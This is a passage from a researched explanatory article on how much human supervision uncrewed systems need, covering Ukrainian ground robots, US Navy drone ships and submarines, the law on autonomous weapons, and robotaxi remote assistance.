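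Driving on doesn't reliably work either. Ukrainska Pravda's *First Medical Battalion releases footage showing how armoured capsule saved defender from FPV drone* (2025) describes an earlier evacuation in which the robot detected a Russian drone and the robot's crew decided to keep going as fast as possible. After four kilometres an FPV drone hit the robot on the second attempt, but the passenger survived without further injury. Russian drones hit both robots even though their crews made opposite decisions, so programmers don't have an obvious human rule to copy.

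After the Bizon was hit, ten or fifteen minutes passed without contact. Burzhui reported that the robot was probably lost and wanted to send up a drone to look. About five minutes later, the wounded man phoned to say he was alive.

Accounts differ on which link failed. ArmyInform says the soldier in the capsule lost the intercom, while Bidochko, citing the white paper *Unmanned Ground Vehicles at the Tactical Edge*, writes that the robot briefly lost communications. If only the intercom failed, the driver may still have had control, and autonomy would have made no difference. If the control link failed, software could have driven the robot home, assuming it still worked after the explosion. But the soldier had jumped out, and without a sensor to detect that the capsule was empty, the robot would have driven home without him.

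The man reached a position of the neighbouring 68th Brigade, whose soldiers took him onward. Tangled netting and bad weather made movement difficult. Drivers then took him to a stabilisation point, where medics treat casualties before sending them to hospital. Doctors amputated his right foot.

The operation took about 12 hours for a 24 km round trip, an average of 2 km/h. The First Medical Battalion's robot averaged 18 km/h, a speed at which the trip would take 80 minutes. Most of the 12 hours must therefore have been spent on things other than driving at full speed, such as loading, hiding, waiting for news and moving the man after the strike. Better driving software would have shortened only part of that time.

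Operators also change a mission's purpose partway through. According to ArmyInform's *Cars No Longer Drive on This Road* (2026), a driver from the 155th Brigade was delivering mines by robot in Pokrovsk when he saw a wounded soldier at the unloading point and decided to evacuate him. A robot programmed to deliver mines could have unloaded them and returned, though soldiers at the position could have radioed for it to stay. *155th Brigade evacuated wounded comrade from Pokrovsk using ground robot* reports that the passenger accidentally covered the camera on the way back, and the driver had to work around the problem. Engineers can prepare software for a blocked camera if they anticipate it, but the driver dealt with it when it happened.

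### How many robots come back

A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal that his unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to operator error. That is a loss rate of about 3% per mission, but the commander chose which 60 missions to talk about, and with only two losses the true rate could easily be below 1% or as high as 10%.

The rescue of a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days was very different. Bidochko reports that the enemy destroyed six robots before the seventh completed a 64 km mission and brought him back. *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (Haladei, 2025) gives the medical battalion's account, in which six attempts failed. An attempt can fail without the robot being destroyed, so fewer than six may have been lost. At a rate of one loss in 30 missions, six losses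 in a row would happen by chance about once in 700 million tries. The danger depends on the route, so no single loss rate covers both a routine supply run and a rescue near enemy positions.

The fleet's size gives a rough check on the average loss rate. Ukraine would have lost about 840 robots in August at one loss in 30, and about 2,500 at one in ten, which is twice the average monthly delivery of 2025. Production has grown since then, so the higher figure is possible, but an average much above one in ten would soon use up the fleet.

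Rivero writes that Russian drones destroy most Ukrainian ground robots, and a self-driving robot would be just as visible to them. Driving software might prevent losses from operator error, like those in the 92nd Brigade's count, once it drives better than the operator does.

A breakdown also creates recovery work. Levytska (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated from outskirts of Pokrovsk* that the 25th Brigade evacuated a damaged robot after it failed to reach its destination near Pokrovsk. The brigade said it does not leave damaged robots behind. Recovering them is as much a choice as a necessity, because Bidochko's economic case for robots depends on armies being willing to lose them.

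### The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days

The best-known claim about a robot working without soldiers beside it comes from the 3rd Assault Brigade. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reports that one armed robot was on combat duty for 45 consecutive days and used machine-gun fire to stop every Russian attempt to break through, and that the brigade took no casualties in the defence. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault for six weeks* (2026) reports that the robot defended an important intersection in the summer of 2025, with its operator about 10 km away. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps called this Ukraine's first fully robotic defence of a position.

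The robot was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. Its maker, DevDroid, prices it at $26,000 to $29,000, and it carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun held infantry position alone for 1.5 months* (2025). Such a gun can fire that many in under a minute of continuous shooting, so somebody has to keep reloading it.

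Charter97 (2026), relaying a Business Insider interview with the unit's commander, reports that a crew serviced the robot every two days from about 4 km behind the line of contact. Each service took about four hours at first, and two hours after the unit bought spare batteries. That makes about 22 services over 45 days, which would have put the robot out of action for about 8% of the time at four hours each, or about 4% at two hours.

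Defence Leaders reports that the robot drove to its forward position at the crossroads each day and withdrew to cover each evening. "Held for 45 days" therefore means that it returned each day for 45 days, and drones or other weapons may have covered the position while the robot was away.

The claim shows that an armed robot can go nearly two days without anyone touching it, if it moves little and has somewhere to hide, but not that it can go that long without anyone controlling it. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), drones watched the area continuously and passed targets to the operator in real time. The operator was in the loop for every shot. People therefore monitored the area and decided when to fire from outside the position, while the armed robot was exposed to the danger there.

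Software could take over some of this. Ukraine already has armed robots with AI-assisted targeting, including one that landed on the Kinburn Spit in July 2026, according to Bidochko. An unmanned gun could in principle fire at anything that moved across the intersection, like the sentry gun discussed at the start. But the 3rd Assault Brigade had a working link and a good view from above, so it had no technical reason to remove the operator. A gun that fired at all movement would also hit civilians, soldiers trying to surrender and its own side.

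All of these accounts originated with the unit, its corps or the robot's manufacturer, which had a product to sell. The lack of Ukrainian casualties is weak evidence about the fighting, because no Ukrainian infantry stood at the position. How hard the Russians tried to take the crossroads matters much more, and independent footage or Russian records could help establish that.

### Assaults without infantry

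Ukraine has also attacked with machines alone. Bidochko reports that Khartiia, a National Guard brigade, conducted the country's first fully robotic ground operation in late 2024. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a Khartiia assault north of Kharkiv in "December last year", which would mean 2025. These may be two operations, or the same operation with one date wrong. In the assault 404 Media describes, Khartiia used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground vehicles, and Russian FPV drones attacked the vehicles as they advanced.

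No infantry took part, but 50 drones probably needed dozens of people to fly, launch and supply them. A "robot-only" assault removes people from where the shooting happens, though it may use as many people as an ordinary small attack.

In April 2026, President Zelenskyy said that unmanned systems had taken an enemy position without infantry or Ukrainian losses for the first time in the war, and that its defenders had surrendered. He didn't say where. A commentary from RAND, an American research institute, *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), calls this a milestone but expects ground robots to matter most in support for the foreseeable future. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, doubts that they can hold ground and compares them to tanks without infantry. The 45-day claim is some evidence against him, though stopping people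 from crossing an intersection is easier than occupying a village. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* points out that soldiers still have to clear trenches. Someone also has to search and guard prisoners.

### Trials in a Latvian forest

NATO armies tested several of these machines in May 2026 at Crystal Arrow, an exercise in southeastern Latvia. Ukrainian, Latvian, Polish and Estonian firms took part, according to C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026). One aim was to learn how the Baltic forest differs from Ukraine.

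Trees can disrupt communications. Developments Today, retelling a report by Breaking Defense, describes the Natrix, a Latvian robot that uses Starlink. A Latvian soldier said dense foliage can quickly weaken the signal or block the terminal's view of the satellites. The Natrix therefore also carries a long-range and a short-range radio as backups. Canadian soldiers flying a small Raven drone in the same exercise also had trouble with their signal near the trees.

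A backup radio may keep the robot under control but carry worse video, and its signal has to pass through the same trees. The soldier also wanted backups so that he would not depend entirely on an American satellite system, which could suddenly become unavailable for political reasons.

Forests are particularly difficult because the canopy weakens the link and hides the robot from the drone overhead, while the undergrowth makes the ground hard for software to interpret. A ground robot is therefore likely to lose its link where driving alone is hardest, whereas an FPV drone that loses its link in the final dive usually has only a short, clear path left to fly.

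Mechanical reliability looked better. In *Ukraine UGV 'Simba' rolls out of the shadows in NATO Baltic exercise* (Breaking Defense, 2026), a reporter watched the Ukrainian robot Simba drive over small trees and rough grassland, and saw videos of it finishing night missions after losing a wheel and being hit by an FPV drone. Such videos tend to show only the robots that survived.

The trials were also smaller than some reports suggest. Developments Today mentions "hundreds" of ground robots, but the Latvian Ministry of Defence planned for only about 500 pieces of equipment of all kinds, along with 2,500 soldiers. The armies were still learning to use the robots. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Ark Robotics UGV used in NATO's Crystal Arrow exercise* that a Latvian battalion used the Ukrainian Ark-1 robot in a combat role for the first time, with current and former Ukrainian soldiers there to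 advise. A representative of Simba's maker told C4ISRNET that ground robots are now at the stage FPV drones were at in 2023.

### How far robots drive themselves

There is little public evidence that robots at the Ukrainian front find their own way over long distances. *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (2025), in the US Army's *Red Diamond* newsletter, describes software that helps uncrewed systems reach a target with "limited human intervention". The article discusses air and ground systems together, so this may mostly mean the terminal guidance that FPV drones already have. The AI on the Kinburn robot helped aim its gun, which is a separate task from driving. The ministry's monthly mission totals do not separate out those in which software did the driving.

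Partial autonomy would probably be useful long before a robot could complete a whole mission by itself. A robot could hold its course across a short stretch with no signal, or reverse along its own tracks until the link returned. Reversing is easier than driving on because the robot has already crossed that ground and recorded the path. But retracing its path isn't safe near the front, where a drone can drop a mine on the tracks a few minutes after the robot has passed.

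## Drone boats and uncrewed submarines: long voyages without a crew to fix faults

Ground robots in Ukraine work within a few kilometres of their mechanics, but a ship halfway across the Pacific may be several days from the nearest dock. Machinery is a bigger problem for an uncrewed ship than fuel or communications, because nobody is aboard to change filters, stop leaks and restart engines. The ship has to manage without this work until it reaches port or somebody comes out to it. Fuel rarely stops it, because a diesel vessel can carry enough for weeks, and a satellite link can reach it almost anywhere. Submarines have a further problem, because radio barely works under water.

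### Sea Hunter's engine

Sea Hunter is a 40-metre diesel trimaran that the defence contractor Leidos designed and built for the US Navy. According to Seapower's *Sea Hunter MDUSV Reaches New Milestone for Autonomy*, it was the first ship to navigate itself from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back without a crew. People from an escort vessel did board it briefly to check the electrical and propulsion systems.

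*The US Navy's Robotic Sea Hunter Warship Uses AI* (2021), a reposted press feature, describes one of these visits. On the way to Hawaii, about 1,500 nautical miles from San Diego, the navigation software was working well, but one of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down in nine-foot swells. Some of the 14 support staff on the escort crossed over in an inflatable boat, and a simple software fix solved the problem.

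An engineer could perhaps have sent that fix by satellite, but someone ashore would first have had to know that software, rather than a broken fuel pipe, had stopped the engine. Knowing that requires sensors on every part that might fail.

If breakdowns that need a person happen at random, the chance of completing a voyage without one is:

chance = e^(−T / M)

where T is the length of the voyage and M the average time between breakdowns. If M is 1,000 hours, the ship has a 90% chance of getting through a 100-hour trip but only a 49% chance of getting through 30 days. A second engine helps a great deal, provided that one fault can't stop both.

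Congress required the Navy to test engines for its planned large uncrewed ships before formal development could begin. NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Achieves Significant Engine Testing Milestones* (2024) reports that four engine configurations each ran for 720 hours, or 30 days. The rules allowed no human intervention or maintenance, according to Americans for Stronger Navy's *How the Navy Just Passed a Major Test for Unmanned Surface Vessels*.

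Four successful engine tests are encouraging, but the sample is small. If each engine had only a 47% chance of lasting 30 days, all four would still pass about one time in twenty. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) describes the Navy's propulsion testing as land-based, so the results are weak evidence of how well an engine would last through weeks of rolling in salt air. The same study suggests that "optionally or lightly manned" would describe the large ships better than "unmanned", because they might sometimes carry a few crew members.

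### Who watched the ships

Between August 2023 and January 2024, the Navy sent four prototypes across the Pacific to Japan and Australia. Sea Hunter, its sister ship Seahawk and the larger Ranger and Mariner sailed a combined 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous navigation, according to DVIDS's *Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 Concludes* (2024).

Commander Jeremiah Daley, who led the unit operating Sea Hunter and Seahawk, said that nobody was aboard either ship except when entering and leaving port. DefenseScoop's *Navy's robo-ship quartet completes 5-month exercise sailing the Pacific* (2024) adds that neither ship has running water or toilets. Defense News' *Navy brings unmanned vessels to Japan to bolster fleet integration* (2023) reports that two larger ships, Ranger and Mariner, always had a qualified captain on the bridge to watch over the navigation software, which engineers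 were still developing. The smaller ships managed without anyone on the bridge, which suggests that the watch on the larger ones was partly a precaution.

Operators first controlled the ships from a centre at Port Hueneme in California, then passed control to teams on nearby warships and at bases ashore. Daley said the exercise had tested how many people this takes, but gave no number.

The total distance makes the ships seem more self-sufficient than they were. It averages about 11,700 nautical miles per ship, which would take 49 days at 10 knots, and the exercise lasted 161 days. The ships must have spent much of the remaining time in port, where mechanics can do a lot of work, or barely moving.

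### The collision off California

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and crashed back into the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two boats, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the stalled boat drifting as the other approaches at high speed.

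A few weeks earlier, in another test, a BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment, but the explanation is plausible because one company's boat running another company's software can fail even if each works well alone.

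The collision is more worrying than the stall, because boats break down and an autonomous boat needs to steer around a stationary one. Reuters doesn't establish whether the moving boat's software missed the obstacle or whether a person could have stopped the boat. A supervisor would have had little time to intervene. At 30 knots, a boat covers about 15 metres a second, so it travels about 60 metres if the supervisor takes four seconds to notice and react.

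Afterwards, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the vessels. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review because of a series of setbacks. Its admiral had lost his job before the collision, after the Naval Inspector General substantiated a complaint against him.

Ukraine has had much more success at sea with less autonomy. Reuters describes the country's drone boats as mostly remote-controlled and puts their cost at close to $250,000 each. Many make one-way attacks, so their engines need to last hours instead of weeks. A pilot can also steer around a stalled boat.

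### Thirty new ships, and one with a carrier

The Navy later changed how it buys medium uncrewed ships, though the sources don't link this to the accidents. Jamison (2026), in *Navy Advances 7 Medium USV Concepts to Prototype Evaluation Phase*, reports that the Navy cancelled a programme it had introduced in 2025 and opened a "marketplace" in March 2026. Companies now bear the development risk and have to demonstrate working vessels at sea.

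A vessel must be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderately rough seas, with up to 25 tonnes of cargo. That takes 100 hours, so a ship could meet the range requirement by running without faults for about four days. This is a much easier test of machinery than running for 30 days.

In September 2026 the Navy announced plans to buy 30 vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average price of $40 million. The first should arrive by the end of September 2027. According to Executive Gov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*, the sea tests covered perceiving the surroundings, navigating under the international collision rules and completing a long mission. The article does not include the number of breakdowns or human interventions, which would be the most useful figures for judging how many staff the ships will need.

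Seahawk moved from prototype to the operational fleet in April 2026, according to OKDiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026). That autumn it became the first uncrewed ship of its size to deploy with an American aircraft carrier group. The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) says the carrier left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives the date as 8 October.

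Leidos re-engineered Seahawk's mechanical and electrical systems to run for months without maintenance. Sailing with a carrier is an easy test of that design, because the escorts can send help. In September a destroyer also practised refuelling with Seahawk.

Leidos (2026) reports 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation for its vessels and software. Thirty ships at sea a third of the time would run for 87,600 hours a year and pass that total in about two months. A fault that occurs once in 14,000 hours would happen about six times a year across the fleet. The new ships will also have different builders and, at least in HII's case, different software, so Leidos's record is only a rough guide to how reliable they will be.

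### Why an operator can't steer a submarine by radio

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains salt. A radio wave drives small electric currents in the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. Higher frequencies fade sooner. The depth at which a wave has fallen to 37% of its original strength is roughly:

depth in metres = 250 / √(frequency in hertz)

In seawater, a 10,000 hertz radio signal loses nearly two-thirds of its amplitude in 2.5 metres, and a signal at satellite phone frequencies does so in a centimetre or so. Very low frequency radio reaches about 20 metres down but carries only slow text, according to *CDMA for Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2021). Sending these messages takes an enormous antenna, so a submarine can receive them but can't answer them.

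Sound travels much farther. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) gives ranges and rates for different frequencies, and *Underwater Optical Wireless Communications, Networking, and Localization* (2018) covers light. The delays in the table are based on a sound speed of 1,500 metres a second.

| Link | Reach | Bits per second | Delay for a message and reply |
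|---|---|---|---|
| Very low frequency radio | About 20 m deep | Slow text | No reply possible |
| Sound, 1–10 kHz | Tens to hundreds of km | Tens to hundreds | 133 seconds at 100 km |
| Sound, 10–100 kHz | A few km | Thousands | 4 seconds at 3 km |
| Light | Tens of metres | Up to billions | Almost none |

*Compressed Underwater Acoustic Communications for Dynamic Interaction with Underwater Vehicles* (2019) points out that the modems add more delay. Even so, a submarine moving at 3 knots covers only about 200 metres in 133 seconds, which is tolerable in open water. The low data rate is a bigger obstacle to supervision. At 100 bits a second, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes over an hour to send, while a position and a battery reading take a second or two. An operator could follow the submarine on a chart and order it home, but couldn't check what its software had identified. The operator also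 needs a ship or buoy within range, and an enemy within range can hear the signals too.

### What speed and sensors cost

Submarines also have a tighter energy budget than surface ships, because a diesel engine needs air. *Multi-AUV Trajectory Learning for Sustainable Underwater IoT with Acoustic Energy Transfer* (2026) treats the hotel load, the power for everything except propulsion, as constant, which gives:

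endurance = battery energy / (k × speed³ + hotel load)

The constant k depends on the hull and propeller. Multiplying endurance by speed gives the range.

Boeing's *Echo Voyager* (2017) gives enough figures for a rough estimate. The vehicle is a 50-ton uncrewed submarine that Boeing developed into the US Navy's Orca. The product sheet omits battery capacity but lists a range of about 150 nautical miles between recharges and an optimal speed of 2.5 to 3 knots. If "optimal" means the speed that gives the longest range, then by the formula, propulsion at that speed uses half as much power as the hotel load.

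Suppose the best speed is 3 knots, and call the propulsion power at that speed one unit. The hotel load is then two units. At 3 knots, 150 nautical miles take 50 hours, so the battery holds 150 unit-hours. The other values follow:

| Speed | Endurance and range, normal hotel load | Endurance and range, doubled hotel load |
|---|---|---|
| 3 knots | 50 hours, 150 nautical miles | 30 hours, 90 nautical miles |
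| 5 knots | 23 hours, 113 nautical miles | 17 hours, 87 nautical miles |
| 8 knots | 7 hours, 57 nautical miles | 6.5 hours, 52 nautical miles |

Speeding up from 3 to 8 knots cuts endurance by 86%. Doubling the hotel load, the power used for everything except propulsion, cuts endurance by 40% at 3 knots but only 9% at 8 knots.

Boeing allots up to 18 kW to payloads, so a heavy sensor load could more than double the hotel load. With a guessed drag coefficient of 0.15 and a propulsion efficiency of 60%, propulsion takes about 3 kW at 3 knots and the hotel load about 6 kW. Adding the full 18 kW would cut the 50 hours to about 17. These estimates would change if "optimal" referred to something else, such as steering, since 2.5 knots is also the vehicle's minimum speed.

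### Coming up to report

Echo Voyager recharges its batteries with a diesel generator and has to rise to snorkel depth to run it, according to UST Media. At 3 knots, it does this about every two days. Satellite radio works near the surface, so the submarine can report and receive new orders while it recharges.

Surfacing exposes the submarine to radar and cameras, and enemy receivers can locate its transmissions. For a submarine 300 metres down, each report also takes about half an hour: about ten minutes to surface at 3 knots and a 20-degree climb, ten for messages and ten to dive again. Reporting every two hours would use a quarter of the mission time, while reporting every two days would use about 1%.

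The longer a submarine stays down, the less accurate its estimate of its position also becomes, because GPS doesn't work under water. Boeing gives an unaided error of 0.15% of the distance travelled, or about 420 metres after 150 nautical miles and 2.8 km after 1,000.

Some navies want uncrewed submarines that can stay submerged for long periods. Anduril (2024) announced a 100-hour voyage by its Dive-XL submarine and planned a fully submerged trip of 1,000 nautical miles for the first half of 2025, which would take about two weeks at 3 knots. Australia's Ghost Shark, which can gather intelligence and strike targets, is based on the Dive-XL. Cowan reported in *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV* that the company expected to deliver the first one in January 2026.

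### Orders instead of a link

Seahawk's operators can set limits in advance and still intervene. According to Leidos, the ship follows waypoints, steers around keep-out zones and switches to another link if one fails. For most of a submerged voyage, limits have to do the work of a live supervisor. A navy that sends a submarine to watch a strait might give it orders like these:

| Limit | Example | How it could fail |
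|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay 1 km inside a marked box | Navigation drifts by more than 1 km |
| Time | Surface every two days and leave after ten | The situation changes between reports |
| Targets | Record warships and ignore other vessels | The software mistakes a trawler for a warship |
| Abort | Leave if water gets in, the battery runs low or two reports fail | A fault disables the sensor that should detect it |

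If the submarine only takes recordings, the trawler mistake wastes some battery. An armed submarine could sink the trawler.

The US Navy wants Orca to covertly lay Hammerhead, a planned mine. The Congressional Research Service describes it as tethered to the seabed and armed with an anti-submarine torpedo, much like the Cold War CAPTOR mine. People would choose where to lay it, but once armed, a mine of this kind releases its torpedo when its sensors detect a suitable target, without anyone approving the shot. Navies therefore had weapons that attacked within preset limits during the Cold War, long before modern AI.

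Even with poor communications, a navy could require an uncrewed submarine to surface for human approval before attacking. If that takes 20 minutes, a ship travelling at 15 knots will have moved five nautical miles, and a submarine cruising at 3 knots won't catch it, though an anchored ship will still be there. A navy would drop the approval step to hit moving targets or to keep the submarine hidden, and it could decide that neither is worth the risk.

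### Does setting limits count as human control?

By the usual definitions, a person who set a weapon's limits a week earlier is out of the loop when it fires, because nobody can intervene. Under Baum and Laux's idea of "anticipatory" oversight, setting those limits counts as oversight. Just Security's account of control covers designers and commanders as well as operators, so it can also include decisions made before launch.

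The law on naval mines offers the best precedent for accepting such limits. The Hague Convention of 1907 bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a guide to the law of war at sea by international lawyers and naval experts, forbids laying mines unless they are neutralised when they break loose or control over them is otherwise lost. Under both, people exercise control by choosing where to lay the mines and ensuring that they become harmless once control is lost, without having to approve each explosion.

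Mines are an imperfect precedent for an uncrewed submarine that searches for targets, because the submarine moves. An anchored mine stays in place, and the 1907 convention requires states to warn shipping about unwatched minefields as soon as military needs allow. To give merchant ships a similar warning about a submarine, its navy would have to announce the whole patrol area and give up secrecy.

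The San Remo Manual also requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who is out of contact with a torpedo for the few minutes it runs could reasonably argue that this duty never arises, because nothing can become apparent to them. The argument is much less convincing if the commander has sent a submarine into busy waters for ten days, knowing that the traffic will change.

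The International Committee of the Red Cross objects that users of autonomous weapons don't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of an attack. In 2021 it proposed limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and in what situations such a weapon may operate. It also called for effective supervision, with people able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A submarine that surfaces every two days could stay within the limits on targets and operation but would struggle to meet the supervision requirement.

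Naval lawyers also disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can legally be a warship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Some lawyers accept a crew ashore. That reading fits Seahawk fairly well because its operators can take over, but it is harder to apply to a submarine whose crew can't contact it for two days at a time.

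Preset limits also depend on how well people write the criteria. Patriot's designers had plenty of time to write theirs, but a Tornado coming in to land still met them. The crew could have waited for the track to change. A submerged weapon has no operator who can wait, so it needs much narrower criteria. A commander who allows it to attack one class of warship, in a small area without civilian traffic, for a few hours, has nearly chosen the target. If the weapon has ten days in a crowded strait, the software chooses which ship of that class to sink.

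## Robotaxis and their remote staff

Unlike a submerged submarine, a robotaxi can nearly always contact a person for help. It works in cities with good mobile networks, goes back to a depot to charge, and has no enemy trying to jam it. Robotaxi companies still employ people to advise the cars remotely, because the software sometimes can't interpret a situation. They also need people for physical jobs such as cleaning a seat or changing a tyre.

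Waymo, a sister company of Google, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report by Mondo.

### How a car asks for help

Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. As Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes, the car sends a remote worker a question about which lane is closed. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the car's software has detected. The worker can then mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a suggested path. The software checks the answer against current sensor data and may follow it, delay following it, or reject it.

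Waymo's remote workers have no steering wheel or pedals. The car's software controls steering and braking. After the car requests help, the software keeps working on the problem and usually solves it before a worker responds. If the car stops and still can't continue, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive it away.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its workers can only advise, and that a truck will pull off the road if its request goes unanswered. Waymo added that its workers don't watch particular cars. Each request goes to an available worker certified for that type of question, and the exchange typically lasts seconds. A US-based team handles collisions and talks to the police.

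A remote worker is in the loop for an action if the car can't take it until the worker approves, even though software does all the steering. For example, a car may wait at a junction until somebody confirms that it may go. If the car can carry on without a reply, the worker's advice is optional. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, has its workers approve manoeuvres that fall outside the car's pre-approved behaviour.

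In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, argues that such a worker may count as a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car may drop from Level 4 to Level 2 for the tens of seconds in which it seeks help. On the car industry's scale of automation, a Level 2 car needs constant human supervision, while a Level 4 car drives itself within set conditions. The comparison goes too far, because a Level 2 driver must be ready to brake at any moment and Waymo's workers can't brake at all. But Koopman is right that a person can determine where a car goes without touching its controls.

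All the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when a remote worker draws a path through a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist, but less so when the worker gets a fact wrong, since the car may have asked because its software couldn't establish that fact. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or unfamiliarity with American traffic law was to blame, but the cause might equally have been simple inattention.

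### Delay and stopping distance

A remote driver, unlike a remote adviser, has to react to what happens on the road. Delay adds to the distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × (reaction time + delay) + speed² / (2 × braking)

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to its centres abroad. If someone were driving the car from abroad, the video would take 250 milliseconds to reach them and the brake command another 250 to return, half a second in all. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

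| Speed | Distance covered in half a second | Stopping distance, driver in the car | Stopping distance, remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 m | 1.0 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 5.9 m | 8.1 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 26 m | 33 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 89 m | 104 m |

At 30 mph the extra distance is more than a car length. A dropped connection would be worse, because a car at that speed covers 27 metres in two seconds.

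Tesla allows remote driving only at low speed. It told Markey that a worker may take direct control only as a last resort, starting from a standstill, and that the car then can't exceed 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool that prompts a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

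Delays varied a lot between the companies that reported them. May Mobility's was usually 100 to 140 milliseconds one way but could reach 500. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and points out that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote advice. There may be no single figure, because a two-second delay could make the answer to "is it clear to pull out?" wrong without affecting the answer to "which lane is closed?"

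### Cars per assistant

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, released some of the earliest public figures on remote assistance in early November 2023, about a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and less than two weeks after it took its driverless fleet off the road. It reported having about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. A car requested help every four or five miles. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive, said that cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time and that many requests resolved themselves before a person looked. At those rates, an assistant with 15 to 20 cars would be busy between 30% and 80% of the time. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

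Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. That makes about 43 cars per assistant. Roughly half of its assistants work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

The ratio looks less impressive on closer inspection. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles a week, and if they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were driving at a typical moment. That leaves 23 moving cars per assistant. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock also takes about 290 full-time employees at 40 hours a week, or one for every ten cars or so. (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo "employs" 70 remote operators, but the company's letter gives 70 as the number on duty.)

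These staff numbers also limit how much help the cars can get. Performance tends to suffer when assistants are busy more than 70% of the time. If they stay within that limit, they can give each moving car just under two minutes of attention per hour, or about 3% of its driving time, which is within the range Vogt gave for Cruise. Waymo's cars may need far less, since the company needs spare staff for busy periods and some requests only involve checking whether a car is clean or empty. Outsiders can't apply the fan-out formula to these staff numbers without knowing the number of requests. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret.

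Tesla has remote centres in Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California, but gave Markey no staff numbers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use teleoperation, in which staff drive the cars remotely. Someone steering one car can't help another, so a fleet that relies heavily on remote driving would need more operators than one whose staff answer short questions.

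### The people the ratio leaves out

Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce, as Waymo points out. Its letter also lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, depot builders and "service specialists" who prepare the cars for passengers. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a depot worker about what passengers leave on the back seats. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, more than 20 times the number of remote assistants implied by Cruise's own ratio.

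People the companies don't employ do some of the work. In The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026), a passenger recalls dozing off on the way home from a party and waking to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have spoken to him. After a shooting in Austin in March 2026, a police officer drove a Waymo out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

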